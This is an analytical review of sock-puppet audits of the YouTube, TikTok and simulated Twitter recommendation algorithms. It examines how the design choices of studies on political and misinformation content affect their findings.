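For each sequence, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three each followed a simple rule: one always took the top recommendation beside the video, one took a random recommendation from the top 30 there, and one took a random recommendation from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated this up to three times for each person to allow for noise, and collected 1,304 sequences in total.

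The bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. In the researchers' statistical model, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top recommendation, 0.016 for random recommendations beside the video and 0.047 for the homepage. These gaps are modest on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, but each far-right video in the first half of the history widened them by 0.002 or 0.003, so 30 such videos would add roughly one standard deviation. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos.

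This is stronger evidence about typical effects than blind clicking from an invented history, because the four bots had the same YouTube history when they separated, one that a real person had built up. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also criticise some earlier audits for having bots watch a higher concentration of extreme videos than any real user does.

The conclusion that recommendations play "if anything, a moderating role" needs some care. The real person's later videos presumably included some that YouTube had recommended, so the experiment compares relying entirely on recommendations with using YouTube as that person did, not with using it without a recommender. It also can't show whether years of recommendations helped form the person's tastes. And the result is less surprising than it sounds, because a system that offered everyone the same popular videos would moderate the viewing of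 anyone who mostly watched far-right videos.

The bots also copied people's viewing imperfectly. To fit months of viewing into two or three days, they watched each video for half as long as the person had and took shorter breaks. They copied only what the person watched on desktop computers, and none of the person's browsing outside YouTube.

### Entering and leaving a bubble

The effect of a watch history also wears off. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) tested this with misinformation on topics such as vaccination, the 9/11 attacks and the moon landing, using ten bots for each topic. In March 2021, each bot watched 40 videos promoting a false claim and then 40 debunking it, for up to 30 minutes each. It recorded the recommendations after each video and ran five searches after every second video. It waited 20 minutes after each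 search to keep that search from affecting the next, so the waiting alone took nearly three days.

The researchers scored each recommended video as 1 if it promoted the claim, −1 if it debunked it and 0 otherwise, and averaged the scores. For search results, they gave more weight to videos near the top of the list. With three results, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and the weighted total is divided by 6. A list with a promoting video first, a neutral one second and a debunking one third therefore scores (3 + 0 − 1) / 6, or 0.33. The same list in reverse order scores −0.33, although a plain average would be zero for both.

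Watching debunking videos generally reduced the misinformation that YouTube recommended, but the effect varied by topic, and in some cases no bubble had formed beforehand. All the bots switched to debunking videos, so the experiment doesn't show whether other videos would have had the same effect. If recently watched videos influence recommendations most, 40 videos on an unrelated topic such as cooking might also have reduced the misinformation.

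Tomlein and colleagues reused many of the videos and search terms from a 2019 audit by Eslam Hussein and colleagues, which allowed a comparison over time. In the meantime, YouTube had promised to reduce misinformation. Tomlein's team found less of it about the moon landing and chemtrails, but more about vaccination and, in part, 9/11. The pandemic had begun between the two audits, so the videos available about vaccines had probably changed as much as the algorithm had.

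Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran a similar test with real histories. Their bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's history. Far-right recommendations beside the videos disappeared after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90. Watching 120 far-right videos first instead of 30 slowed the change on the homepage but not beside the videos. This fits the recency bias that Chandio and colleagues found, but suggests it applies mainly to the list beside the video. An auditor who recorded only one of the two lists would misjudge how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations.

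### Russian and Kyrgyz videos in Kyrgyzstan

Most of these audits concern American politics, but *Empire Amplifier* examines a fear among parents and other caregivers in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube was teaching children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. The researchers ran puppets on machines in Bishkek, the capital, and in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. Assistants at a university in Bishkek labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand, because no available software could recognise spoken Kyrgyz.

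In each place, 232 new puppets recorded the first six videos on the homepage. Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common in Bishkek, and the mix in Kochkor was not significantly different. YouTube may ignore differences between regions of the country, or it may have been unable to tell that the machines in Kochkor were in a village.

Other puppets watched ten videos in Kyrgyz or Russian, suited to either a child or an adult, and then browsed for eight steps. Those that had watched Kyrgyz videos suited to an adult continued to get mostly Kyrgyz recommendations. Those that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos also got mostly Kyrgyz recommendations at first, but by the eighth step English videos and videos without words each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones.

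These puppets browsed at random, so the criticism of blind clicking applies to them. Each time a puppet opened a video in English or Russian, it gave YouTube a signal to recommend more of them. A child who wanted Kyrgyz cartoons might have kept the recommendations in Kyrgyz for longer. But the researchers had seen toddlers choose videos by pointing at the preview images, so random clicking may be fairly realistic for that age group.

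The audit also tested a possible remedy by simulating a child using a parent's phone. A puppet watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults and then ten for children, and its recommendations stayed mostly in Kyrgyz. This puppet had watched twice as many Kyrgyz videos as one imitating a child with their own phone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing a phone from that of a longer Kyrgyz viewing history. The distinction hardly matters to a parent deciding whether to buy a child a phone.

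### Starting without a history in France

Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, gave their puppets no history so they could measure what YouTube recommends before it has any data on the viewer. During the French presidential campaign, from January to April 2022, they ran over 12,000 sessions in fresh browsers. Each puppet opened a random video from YouTube's French news section, watched for about five minutes and let autoplay select four more. The researchers recorded about 20 recommendations at each step.

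Recommendations from television, radio, newspapers and news websites fell from about 210,000 at the first step to 150,000 at the fifth, while those from politicians and independent creators on YouTube rose from 51,000 to 65,000. Figeac and colleagues conclude that YouTube favours its own creators over established journalism even without a viewing history. Recommendations clearly shifted towards these creators during the session, but established outlets had four times as many at the first step and still had more than twice as many at the fifth.

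Among politicians' channels, those of the far left and far right received almost all the recommendations. The paper reports 444,116 for the far left and 150,927 for the far right, compared with 643 for the centre. The two large figures can't be right, because together they exceed the study's total number of recommendations for YouTube creators, a group that includes these politicians. The sample sizes in the paper's statistical models imply about 88,000 for the far left and 15,000 for the far right. The imbalance is very large with either set of figures.

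The cause is harder to identify because, as Figeac and colleagues acknowledge, their design can't distinguish a bias in the algorithm from a difference in which videos were available. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, was a prominent video creator, whereas only two centrist channels appeared among the 1,000 most recommended sources. A television interview with a centrist politician would count as television rather than as a centrist source. Even a puppet without a history had already opened one video when it received its first recommendations, and the work of Chandio and colleagues suggests that this input matters a great deal.

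### Browsing outside YouTube

Nearly all these audits count only the videos watched on YouTube as a viewer's history. Google states in its privacy policy that it may also personalise content using people's activity on other websites that use its services, such as Google Analytics. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) are testing whether reading the news on other websites changes what YouTube recommends.

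The puppets first watch a sports video, because the YouTube homepage stays empty for someone who has watched nothing. They then visit 20 news articles a day for five days and return to YouTube after each round. All of them browse without logging in, some in Chrome, which allows tracking by default, and others in Brave, which blocks it.

In preliminary results from 100 puppets, recommendations in Chrome became slightly more similar to claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Average text similarity rose by 0.0134, on a measure with a maximum of 1. It did not rise in Brave, so a general change in YouTube's recommendations over those days is a less likely explanation.

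The increase is tiny, and Chouaki and colleagues don't yet report a confidence interval or results for the control puppets that visited no articles. Chrome and Brave also differ in ways other than tracking. Another weakness of the measure is that a video refuting a false claim uses much the same words as one promoting it, a problem Chandio and colleagues had noticed in a similar measure. YouTube might therefore have been recommending more fact-checks.

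If the effect is real, it applies to even the most careful of the earlier designs. The bots of Hosseinmardi and colleagues copied what people watched on YouTube but not what they read elsewhere, so YouTube may have had information about the real viewers that it could not have had about the bots.

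## TikTok: repeating earlier audits and checking what the platform recorded

For an investigation published in July 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* ran automated TikTok accounts, each programmed with particular interests. The best-known account posed as a 24-year-old from Kentucky. It watched each video in its main feed once, except those with tags such as #sad, #depression and #anxiety, which it watched twice. After 224 videos and 36 minutes, 93% of the videos TikTok showed the account were about depression. Most of the newspaper's other accounts also ended up in "rabbit holes", where almost every video matched their interest.

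The newspaper did not publish a detailed description of its experiments. In *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, Aarne (2022) pieced together what it had done and tried to repeat it in the autumn of 2021, mostly from Finland, but found no rabbit holes.

### What a few accounts can prove

One account is enough to show that TikTok could fill a feed with depressing videos in about half an hour. But the Kentucky account was set up with sadness as its only interest. Probably very few people are like that, and the investigation couldn't show how many real users had a similar feed.

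Running a few more accounts helps, but only with claims about accounts configured the same way. If an auditor runs five identical, independent accounts and all five reach harmful videos within an hour, the auditor can be 95% confident that this would happen to at least 55% of accounts with that configuration, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. If none of the five reaches a harmful video, the true rate could still be as high as 45% at the same confidence level. Small audits are therefore much better at showing that something happens than at showing that it doesn't, and Aarne was trying to show that something doesn't happen.

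Most of Aarne's accounts skipped every video except those whose tags matched an interest, such as politics, school or frisbee golf. They watched the matching videos twice or liked them. None of the accounts clearly received more videos on its topic than baseline accounts that watched everything once. The school account provides the best evidence. Over 27 hours it scrolled through roughly 10,000 videos and watched about 3.5% of them twice, giving TikTok some 350 signs of its interest. One of the politics accounts found a matching video only about once in 600 videos, which gave TikTok very little to learn from.

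The attempt to copy the Kentucky account had the same problem. Aarne connected through Atlanta, but TikTok required a US phone number to open an account, so the sock puppet browsed without logging in. It ran for one session of nearly six hours. The first video about depression was around the 700th it saw, and only one more followed. Until that first one, the sock puppet had watched every video exactly once, which gave TikTok no indication of its interests. The session suggests that a new American visitor saw few such videos by default, but it provides almost no evidence of how TikTok would have responded to someone who kept lingering on them.

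Aarne thinks TikTok had changed its system in response to the newspaper. This is plausible because TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid showing many similar videos in a row on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting. But the Finnish accounts also differed from the American ones in many ways. There were few Finnish political videos to recommend, possibly from only a few dozen active creators. The sock puppets used TikTok's website on Linux desktops, often shared an internet address and watched for hours at a time. Aarne doubts that any of this explains the result, but did not have time to test shorter sessions, which might have produced a different result if TikTok limits how many videos on one topic it shows per session.

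### Repeating two academic audits

Two academic studies became the basis for a more systematic replication. In 2022 Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman reported that following a creator affected a sock puppet's feed more than anything else they tested, and that watching a video for longer had about as much effect as liking it. In 2024 Karan Vombatkere and colleagues combined sock puppets with data donated by real users. They estimated that TikTok chose 30–50% of videos based on the user's interests. Their ranking of the signals was much the same as Boeker and Urman's.

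In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) set out to repeat both studies. They spent about nine person-months on it. The code from the 2022 study lacked essential parts, and the link to the 2024 study's code no longer worked. Some of the original sock puppets had followed a sports event that was long over. In some of the earlier experiments, the sock puppets had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. TikTok had also changed, with about one video in four now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream.

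The new audit ran in January and February 2025 through TikTok's website. Each scenario ran a control account and a personalised account at the same time. Each account went through 250 videos per run, in four runs about a day apart.

| Input | Personalised account | Control account |
|---|---|---|
| None | Watched every video in full | Did the same |
| Location | Connected through Germany, France, Romania or Ukraine | Connected through the US |
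| Watch time, random videos | Watched 25 videos per run for 50%, 75%, 100% or 200% of their length | Watched everything for 25%, or for 100% in the last case |
| Watch time, by interest | Watched videos with certain hashtags for 50%, 200% or 400% of their length | Watched everything for 25%, or for 100% in the last two cases |
| Likes | Liked ten random videos per run, or all those with certain hashtags or by 30 popular creators | Watched the same way but liked nothing |
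| Follows | Followed five or ten random creators per run | Watched the same way but followed nobody |

The researchers ran four of the 17 scenarios twice, so they used 42 accounts. Only five of these accounts liked videos, and only two followed creators.

With no treatment, the feeds of the two accounts were 10% similar on average, compared with the 35% Boeker and Urman had found. Mosnar and colleagues conclude that TikTok's recommendations had become much more diverse.

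The 10% and 35% figures may not be comparable. As the researchers describe their measure, they compared the hashtags of every video in one feed with those of every video in the other, then averaged the results. Even identical feeds can score low this way. If two accounts both receive one video tagged "cat" and one tagged "football", only two of the four possible pairs match, so the feeds are 50% similar. The videos within a single account's feed were about 20% similar to one another, so two accounts with identical feeds would also have scored about 20%. By that standard, 10% is fairly high, and the earlier study's 35% is surprisingly high unless its feeds were much more uniform or Boeker and Urman calculated similarity differently.

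The paper's own figures are also hard to reconcile. Control accounts with the same setup had similarities of 2% to 28% in the noise analysis, but American control accounts had similarities of 25% to 38% in the location analysis. Feeds may well have become more varied since 2021, but these numbers don't show by how much.

### How the choice of measure changed the findings

Mosnar and colleagues compared videos' hashtags in two ways. The strict measure was the Jaccard index of the two videos' hashtags. The lenient measure counted two videos as completely similar if they shared a hashtag or if a hashtag on one was part of a hashtag on the other. For example, a video tagged "cat" and "funny" and another tagged "cutecat", "kitten" and "sofa" are 0% similar on the strict measure and 100% similar on the lenient one.

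The apparent effect of location depended heavily on the choice of similarity measure. On the strict measure, the American control accounts were 25–38% similar to each other, while most comparisons involving the foreign accounts gave figures about a tenth as large, so location appeared to change almost everything. On the lenient measure, the corresponding figures were 80–90% and around 65%, suggesting a moderate effect.

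Neither measure is quite right for comparing countries. The stricter one does not match a French cooking video tagged "cuisine" with an American one tagged "cooking", so part of the measured difference between countries comes from language. The lenient one can produce false matches, since "vacation" and "education" both contain "cat".

A third measure was video popularity. The researchers expected a feed to move towards less popular videos as TikTok learned what an account liked, so they compared the average views of the first 125 videos with those of the last 125.

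| Type of scenario | Change for control accounts | Change for personalised accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Random likes and follows | −18% | −67% |
| Likes by interest or creator | −66% | −64% |
| Random watch time | −38% | −2% |
| Watch time by interest | −64% | −70% |

In the first row, the apparent effect of random likes and follows is 49 points, which is about the size of the noise. The control accounts in the first two rows were all instructed to watch every video in full and never like or follow anything, yet views fell by 18% for one group and 66% for the other, a difference of 48 points.

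On the lenient hashtag measure, watching videos was the strongest signal and following was the second strongest. The similarity between control and personalised accounts fell by 2.1 percentage points when the personalised accounts watched random videos for longer, and by 1.4 points when they chose those videos by interest. Liking random videos made the feeds more similar to the controls' feeds, which the researchers interpret as TikTok exploring a wider range of topics. The changes are small and come from few accounts, so I would not put much weight on the ranking.

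When the researchers instead measured the share of videos that matched an account's chosen hashtags, it rose steadily for accounts that watched those videos for longer. For accounts that liked them, the share fell until around the 1,000th video, then rose above that of the accounts that watched for longer. Each account was supposed to see only 1,000 videos, so it is unclear where the later ones came from.

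Watching only part of a video had little effect on this measure, watching it twice had only slightly more, and watching it four times had a strong effect. The earlier studies had found little extra effect from watching more than 75% of a video. Averaged over the whole audit, about 36% of videos matched the chosen hashtags, within the range Vombatkere's team had reported. However, those hashtags included "love", "fun", "food" and "dog", so many of the matching videos would have appeared in anyone's feed.

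### The missing likes and follows

After the audit, Mosnar and colleagues checked whether TikTok had recorded what their sock puppets did. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers requested this data for their accounts and compared it with their own logs.

TikTok's viewing histories matched the software's activity almost exactly. For most accounts, though, TikTok's records were missing the likes and follows, even though the software had clicked those buttons.

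The likes and follows seem to be missing because of a problem with TikTok's website, not because TikTok identified the accounts as bots and ignored them. The researchers looked at ordinary accounts that used only the website, and likes and follows were missing from their data too, while actions that people took in the phone app appeared as expected. The website's follow button apparently did not work properly even for real users.

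The missing actions may or may not have reached the recommender. TikTok might use a like to choose videos but leave it out of the copy of the data it gives to users. But if the likes never arrived, the accounts that were supposed to like videos were additional control accounts, since only liking distinguished them.

An invented example shows how this could reverse a ranking. Suppose liking videos on a topic raises that topic's share of the feed by 20 percentage points when TikTok receives the likes, but it receives them from only one account in ten. The average measured effect is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. If watching for longer raises the share by 5 points and TikTok always registers it, the auditor will report that watching for longer matters more than twice as much as liking, even though likes have four times the effect when TikTok receives them.

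With the platform's records, an auditor could correct for this by dividing the measured effect by the share of accounts whose likes were recorded, which gives 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 points. This correction assumes that unrecorded likes had no effect, and it multiplies the margin of error by ten, so an estimate of 2 points give or take 1 becomes 20 give or take 10. Having the likes recorded in the first place would be far better.

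The check undermines the audit's most striking conclusion, that watching had replaced following as the strongest signal. The audit compared watching, which TikTok had definitely recorded, with two signals, including following, that TikTok might never have received. Boeker and Urman had also used the website and found that following had a strong effect, so the website may have passed on follows in 2021 and later stopped. That would produce the same reversal even if the recommender had not changed. Mosnar and colleagues acknowledge that the missing actions may have biased their comparison.

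The apparent pattern for likes, in which exploration is followed by strong personalisation, is also in doubt. Likes can have caused it only if TikTok received at least some of them. Otherwise it must have come from something else, possibly chance. The researchers repeated several scenarios with new accounts and got similar results, but this would not reveal a fault that affected every repetition.

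The conclusions about watch time are better supported because the viewing histories matched. But they may not apply to most users, since people mainly use TikTok on their phones.

Auditors would benefit from checking a platform's records before the main experiment, and the check takes little effort. They could create a few accounts, like some videos, request the accounts' data and switch to the phone app if the likes are missing. TikTok's explanations of why it recommended a video are a poor substitute for this check. Mosnar and colleagues describe a 2024 audit by Sepehr Mousavi and colleagues in which some explanations cited actions the sock puppet had never taken, such as commenting on a similar video.

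### Proxy servers in the wrong country

Mosnar and colleagues also found that some of the proxy servers they had rented to make accounts appear to be in a particular country were not located where the provider claimed. They suspect that this contributed to bans. TikTok banned 20 of the 42 accounts, five towards the end of the audit and 15 afterwards. Accounts set to Italy disappeared so quickly that the researchers had to drop that country.

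A proxy in the wrong place can also spoil the comparison. On the strict measure, the account in Germany was an exception because its feed resembled those of the American control accounts. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that TikTok flagged the account as suspicious, which cut its runs short and left fewer videos to compare. But the same pattern would have appeared if TikTok had identified the proxy as being in the United States. With only one account per country, the audit can't distinguish a misplaced proxy from a real difference between Germany and France.

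### Cloning an account's history

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran TikTok's phone app on simulated Android devices instead of using the website. They also got around the problem that accounts with the same instructions soon build up different histories.

The researchers solved this by cloning accounts. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about what one account had watched and skipped, then sent equivalent messages from new accounts. TikTok treated the new accounts as if they had the same viewing history, although they hadn't watched anything. The researchers could then have one clone skip cooking videos and another continue to watch them.

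To test whether this worked, the researchers made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. They then retrieved the next 200 recommendations for each of the clones, the original and three accounts without a history, using a method that didn't tell TikTok whether anyone had watched the videos. All four clones received far more cooking videos than the accounts without a history, and none differed significantly from the original. This is good evidence that the copied histories reached the recommender, but weaker evidence that the clones were equivalent to the original, because 200 videos per account is a small sample. At the researchers' 99% confidence level, even cooking-video shares of 30% and 40% would not differ significantly.

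Kaplan and colleagues used the clones to study how well people can remove a topic they no longer want to see. Each original account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 videos from the results, then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed and watched only those on its topic. Cooking and betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. For accounts that skipped every video, 8.5% of the feed was about cooking, 1.5% about fitness and 1.5% about betting.

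In an initial test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for clones that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that marked each one "Not interested". This last share did not differ significantly from the share for accounts without a history. Users can find the "Not interested" option only by opening the share menu or holding a finger on the video.

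The researchers then ran the experiment five times for each topic. After 200 videos of skipping or marking, some clones began watching the topic again while others kept rejecting it. The researchers called it a relapse if the clone that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than the clone that did not.

| Topic | Runs in which "Not interested" worked better than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
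|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button's advantage over skipping is probably real. The accounts that used the button watched each unwanted video before marking it, which should have counted as a sign of interest, yet they often received fewer such videos than the accounts that skipped. The result also confirms that TikTok received the button presses, since they could not otherwise have reduced the topic further. An auditor who finds a clear effect therefore has less need to check the platform's records than one who finds none.

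The relapses are harder to interpret. When an account starts watching fitness videos again, TikTok would be expected to recommend more of them, as it would for a new account that did the same. Kaplan and colleagues did not include new accounts that started watching at that point, so they can't say whether the old interest returned faster than a new one would have formed. After "Not interested", accounts received so few videos on the topic that they had few opportunities to show renewed interest, much like Aarne's copy of the Kentucky account. This may be one reason there were fewer relapses among them.

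The clones could also have provided a better noise baseline. In each run, the researchers initially gave two identical clones the same treatment, but added their results together before testing for a difference. Comparing the two clones would have shown how much identical accounts diverge over 200 videos.

### Later audits through the website

Most of the researchers on the 2025 replication, including Mosnar, work at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Slovakia. KInIT's two later TikTok audits, on advertising to minors and on polarising topics, again used the website and sock puppets that liked videos. Its report *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) describes the software behind these audits, which logs the time of every like, takes a screenshot each second and saves the network traffic. These records show what the sock puppet did and what appeared on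 its screen. The report describes no comparison with TikTok's own data.

The missing likes probably matter less here, because the sock puppets watched every matching video in full as well as liking and bookmarking it. If TikTok ignored the likes and bookmarks, it could still infer the accounts' interests from what they watched. The audits can't show which of the three actions had an effect, and the accounts may have signalled less interest than the researchers intended.

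The results of the advertising audit suggest that TikTok registered the declared ages. Formal ads made up 515 of the 4,700 videos shown to the three adults (11%), but only 28 of the 2,395 shown to the three minors (1.2%). This gap would be hard to explain if TikTok had ignored the birth dates, although the beauty pair did not follow the pattern.

TikTok strongly tailored creators' commercial posts to both minors and adults. Solarova and colleagues estimated the effect at 84 to 93 percentage points for the minors and 60 to 87 for the adults. TikTok may not have been treating these posts as advertising, since an account that watches only beauty videos will receive many of them, including some that are promotional. To find out whether TikTok tailored commercial posts more than other videos, the researchers would have needed to classify the topics of the non-commercial videos too. Their legal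 argument doesn't depend on this, because minors received tailored commercial posts either way. Only 14 of the 237 such posts that the minors saw carried the required label.

KInIT's software may also send TikTok an unintended signal, because each video plays while the software decides whether it matches the account's interest. KInIT notes that spending more than a few seconds on a clip of 10 to 15 seconds could suggest interest. A three-second delay is 30% of a ten-second video but only 5% of a one-minute video, so a sock puppet that rejects both may appear to prefer short videos.

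The other audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, covered vaccination, climate change, the flat-earth conspiracy theory and US politics. Its main experiment, in September 2025, trained eight accounts on each topic, half on each side of the issue. For the next 15 days, the accounts engaged with videos that matched their topic and position, and with any cooking videos they came across. The politics accounts received 5,117 videos on their topic in total, the flat-earth accounts 735, the vaccination accounts 126 and the climate accounts six. Cooking videos came to dominate all the feeds except those of the politics accounts.

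The researchers see signs that TikTok suppresses topics associated with misinformation. They argue that popularity alone can't explain the difference, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics have been used a similar number of times. But those totals include old videos, and TikTok may have had many more new videos about politics to recommend.

The accounts' own behaviour also favoured cooking. Suppose a feed initially contains five cooking videos and one vaccine video in every hundred. An account that responds to both in the same way gives TikTok five signs of an interest in cooking for every sign of an interest in vaccines, and the gap can then widen without any suppression. Accounts that skipped the cooking videos would have tested this explanation. Missing likes can't easily explain the differences between topics, because they would have affected all of the accounts.

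In January 2026 the researchers ran four more accounts that watched political videos from both sides. On a scale from −1 (every political video opposes the right) to +1 (every one supports it), the accounts' feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. If the scale is proportional, the share of videos opposing the right rose from about 85% to 90%. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues had audited TikTok during the 2024 presidential race and found a skew towards Republican content.

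The two results don't necessarily conflict. TikTok may have changed its recommender, or its users may have been posting more criticism of Donald Trump in January 2026 than during the campaign. The researchers suggest that current events may explain part of their result. To separate these explanations, an auditor would need to know which political videos were available on TikTok at the time and which ones it recommended.

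## A simulated Twitter: testing audit designs against a known algorithm

Outside auditors could not tell whether TikTok had suppressed climate videos or had few to recommend. The tests of audit designs on YouTube showed that an auditor's choices change the result, but did not show which result was most accurate. Researchers who build their own recommender know every post it could have shown and every input it used, so they can run an audit on it and check the result against what the recommender actually did.

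In a simulation, the researcher can also give the same user two feeds built from the same posts at the same moment. Any difference between them must come from the ranking rule, so the researcher doesn't need duplicate accounts to measure noise.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) built a simulated Twitter for *Auditing the audits*. They wanted to know how an audit's findings depend on the number of accounts a sock puppet follows and the number of posts it reads, and whether averages over all users hide political differences.

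### Building the platform

Twitter ranked posts partly by how likely the user was to engage with them. To imitate this, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained models to predict likes and retweets, using timelines that volunteers had donated through a browser add-on called Horus. The 739 active volunteers supplied 16.7 million impressions (an impression is one appearance of a post in one user's feed), 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets between October 2022 and January 2024.

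The models use 28 inputs, including the post's age, the author's number of followers, and how close the author is to the last person whose post the user liked. Closeness depends on who follows whom. None of the inputs describes what a post is about.

The simulated users were copies of 6,363 real accounts that took part in French political discussion. Each logged in once a day for 15 days. The simulation collected posts and retweets from the previous 18 hours by the accounts they followed, then arranged them into two feeds. The chronological feed put the newest posts first. The ranked feed ordered posts by the sum of their predicted chances of a like and a retweet, so a post with chances of 3% and 1% scored 0.04 and appeared above one that scored 0.03. Users read between 5 and 100 posts per session, with a median of 30, to match the donated data.

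### Measuring amplification

Amplification compares how much exposure a set of posts gets in the two feeds:

amplification = (exposure in ranked feeds ÷ exposure in chronological feeds) − 1

Exposure can mean either reach (the number of users who see at least one of the posts) or the total number of impressions. In an invented example, 60 users each see one post by a party's politicians in their chronological feeds. In the ranked feeds, 27 users see one post and another 27 see two.

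| Measure | Chronological | Ranked | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 60 | 54 | 54/60 − 1 = −10% |
| Impressions | 60 | 81 | 81/60 − 1 = +35% |

The simulation produced a very similar result. For far-left users, ranking lowered the reach of the far-left party LFI by 9.7% but raised its impressions by 34.4%. An auditor who measured only reach would conclude that these users saw less of their own side.

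Zero amplification means only that the posts do as well as they would in a chronological feed, which isn't neutral because it favours people who post often.

### Two audits with eight puppets each

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti chose the two settings because earlier sock puppet audits of Twitter had fixed them somewhat arbitrarily. *Auditing algorithmic bias on Twitter* (Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2021) and *More Accounts, Fewer Links* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2021) report two such audits, both from the spring of 2020.

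| | Bartley and colleagues | Bandy and Diakopoulos |
|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Four pairs, with one puppet on each type of feed | Eight, each recording both feeds |
| Accounts each puppet followed | 55 to 59 | About 60 to 690 |
| Posts per session | At least 15 | First 50 in each feed |
| Sessions | Six a day | Two a day for 30 days |
| Likes and retweets | None | None |

Bartley's puppets followed a random selection of popular accounts that were for or against science on COVID-19. Bandy and Diakopoulos instead modeled their puppets on real people. They sorted 9,020 followers of members of the US Congress into eight communities, found the person in each whose follows most resembled those of the other members, and had a puppet follow almost all the accounts that person followed.

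Bartley and colleagues found that the ranked feed showed older and more popular posts and distributed exposure less equally among the accounts a puppet followed. Bandy and Diakopoulos found more than twice as many different accounts in the ranked feed as in the chronological one. Both findings can be true because Twitter also inserted posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

The simulation can't check the second finding. It inserted no outside posts, and it showed at most one post per account in each session, so the top ten accounts could supply no more than 20% of a 50-post session. In the chronological feeds that Bandy and Diakopoulos recorded, the top ten accounts supplied 45% of posts on average. The simulation therefore left out much of the repetition that Twitter's ranking had reduced.

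### How many accounts to follow and how many posts to read

Both settings changed the apparent effect of ranking on the age of posts.

| Setting in the simulation | Median age, chronological | Median age, ranked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 10 to 100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Follows a realistic number | 0.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Reads 10 posts | 0.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
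| Reads 50 posts | 1.1 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

An audit whose puppets followed at most 100 accounts would find only about half the realistic gap. Nearly all of this difference comes from the chronological feed, because someone who follows 50 accounts soon scrolls back several hours, while someone who follows a thousand always has posts from the last few minutes. The puppet's settings can therefore alter the measured effect of an algorithm by changing the chronological baseline.

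The range of accounts in the feed shows a similar pattern. Measured as an equivalent number of equally common accounts, it was about 30% smaller in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed with realistic session lengths, and 40% smaller with only ten posts per session. The difference also grew with the number of accounts a user followed. The paper's figures and conclusion suggest that puppets with few follows would underestimate the difference, although one sentence in the paper suggests they would overestimate it.

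This is because two rankings overlap more when the user reads a larger share of the available posts. If 60 posts are available and the user reads 50, any two rankings must have at least 40 of those posts in common. If 600 are available, they might have none in common. Following few accounts and having long sessions therefore both make the two feeds more alike. Bartley's puppets followed few accounts but may have had fairly short sessions, so the two errors would partly cancel. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't simulate that combination, so the net error is unknown.

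The simulation also shows why an audit of exposure needs a chronological control. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account gets the same share and approaches 1 when a single account gets everything. With 50 posts per session, impressions in the ranked feed were 35.6% more unequal than the number of posts each account had published. In the chronological feed, they were 30.7% more unequal. Most of this increase came from reading a limited number of posts, and the ranked feed was only about 4% more unequal than the chronological one.

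It is less clear which settings are realistic. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say that three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts. In six of the eight American communities that Bandy and Diakopoulos studied, the median user followed 140 or fewer. The right number of accounts for a puppet to follow depends on whom it is supposed to represent. The session lengths come from desktop browsers, so they may not apply to phones.

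Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not test a more important setting, whether the puppets like posts. They could have deleted the simulated users' past likes and measured how much the ranking changed. Closeness to recently liked authors was among the most influential inputs in their simulation, but the puppets in both 2020 audits never liked or retweeted anything. Bartley's web page on the project, also called *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter*, describes a ten-month follow-up with about 30 puppets, some of which favoured pro-science or anti-science accounts when they liked posts.

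### Does the ranking favour the right?

Twitter could study its ranking on a much larger scale. When it introduced the ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. The study measured the reach of posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020, adjusting for the groups' different sizes.

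In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party was amplified significantly more than the main left-wing one. In the UK, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The exception was Germany, where the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones.

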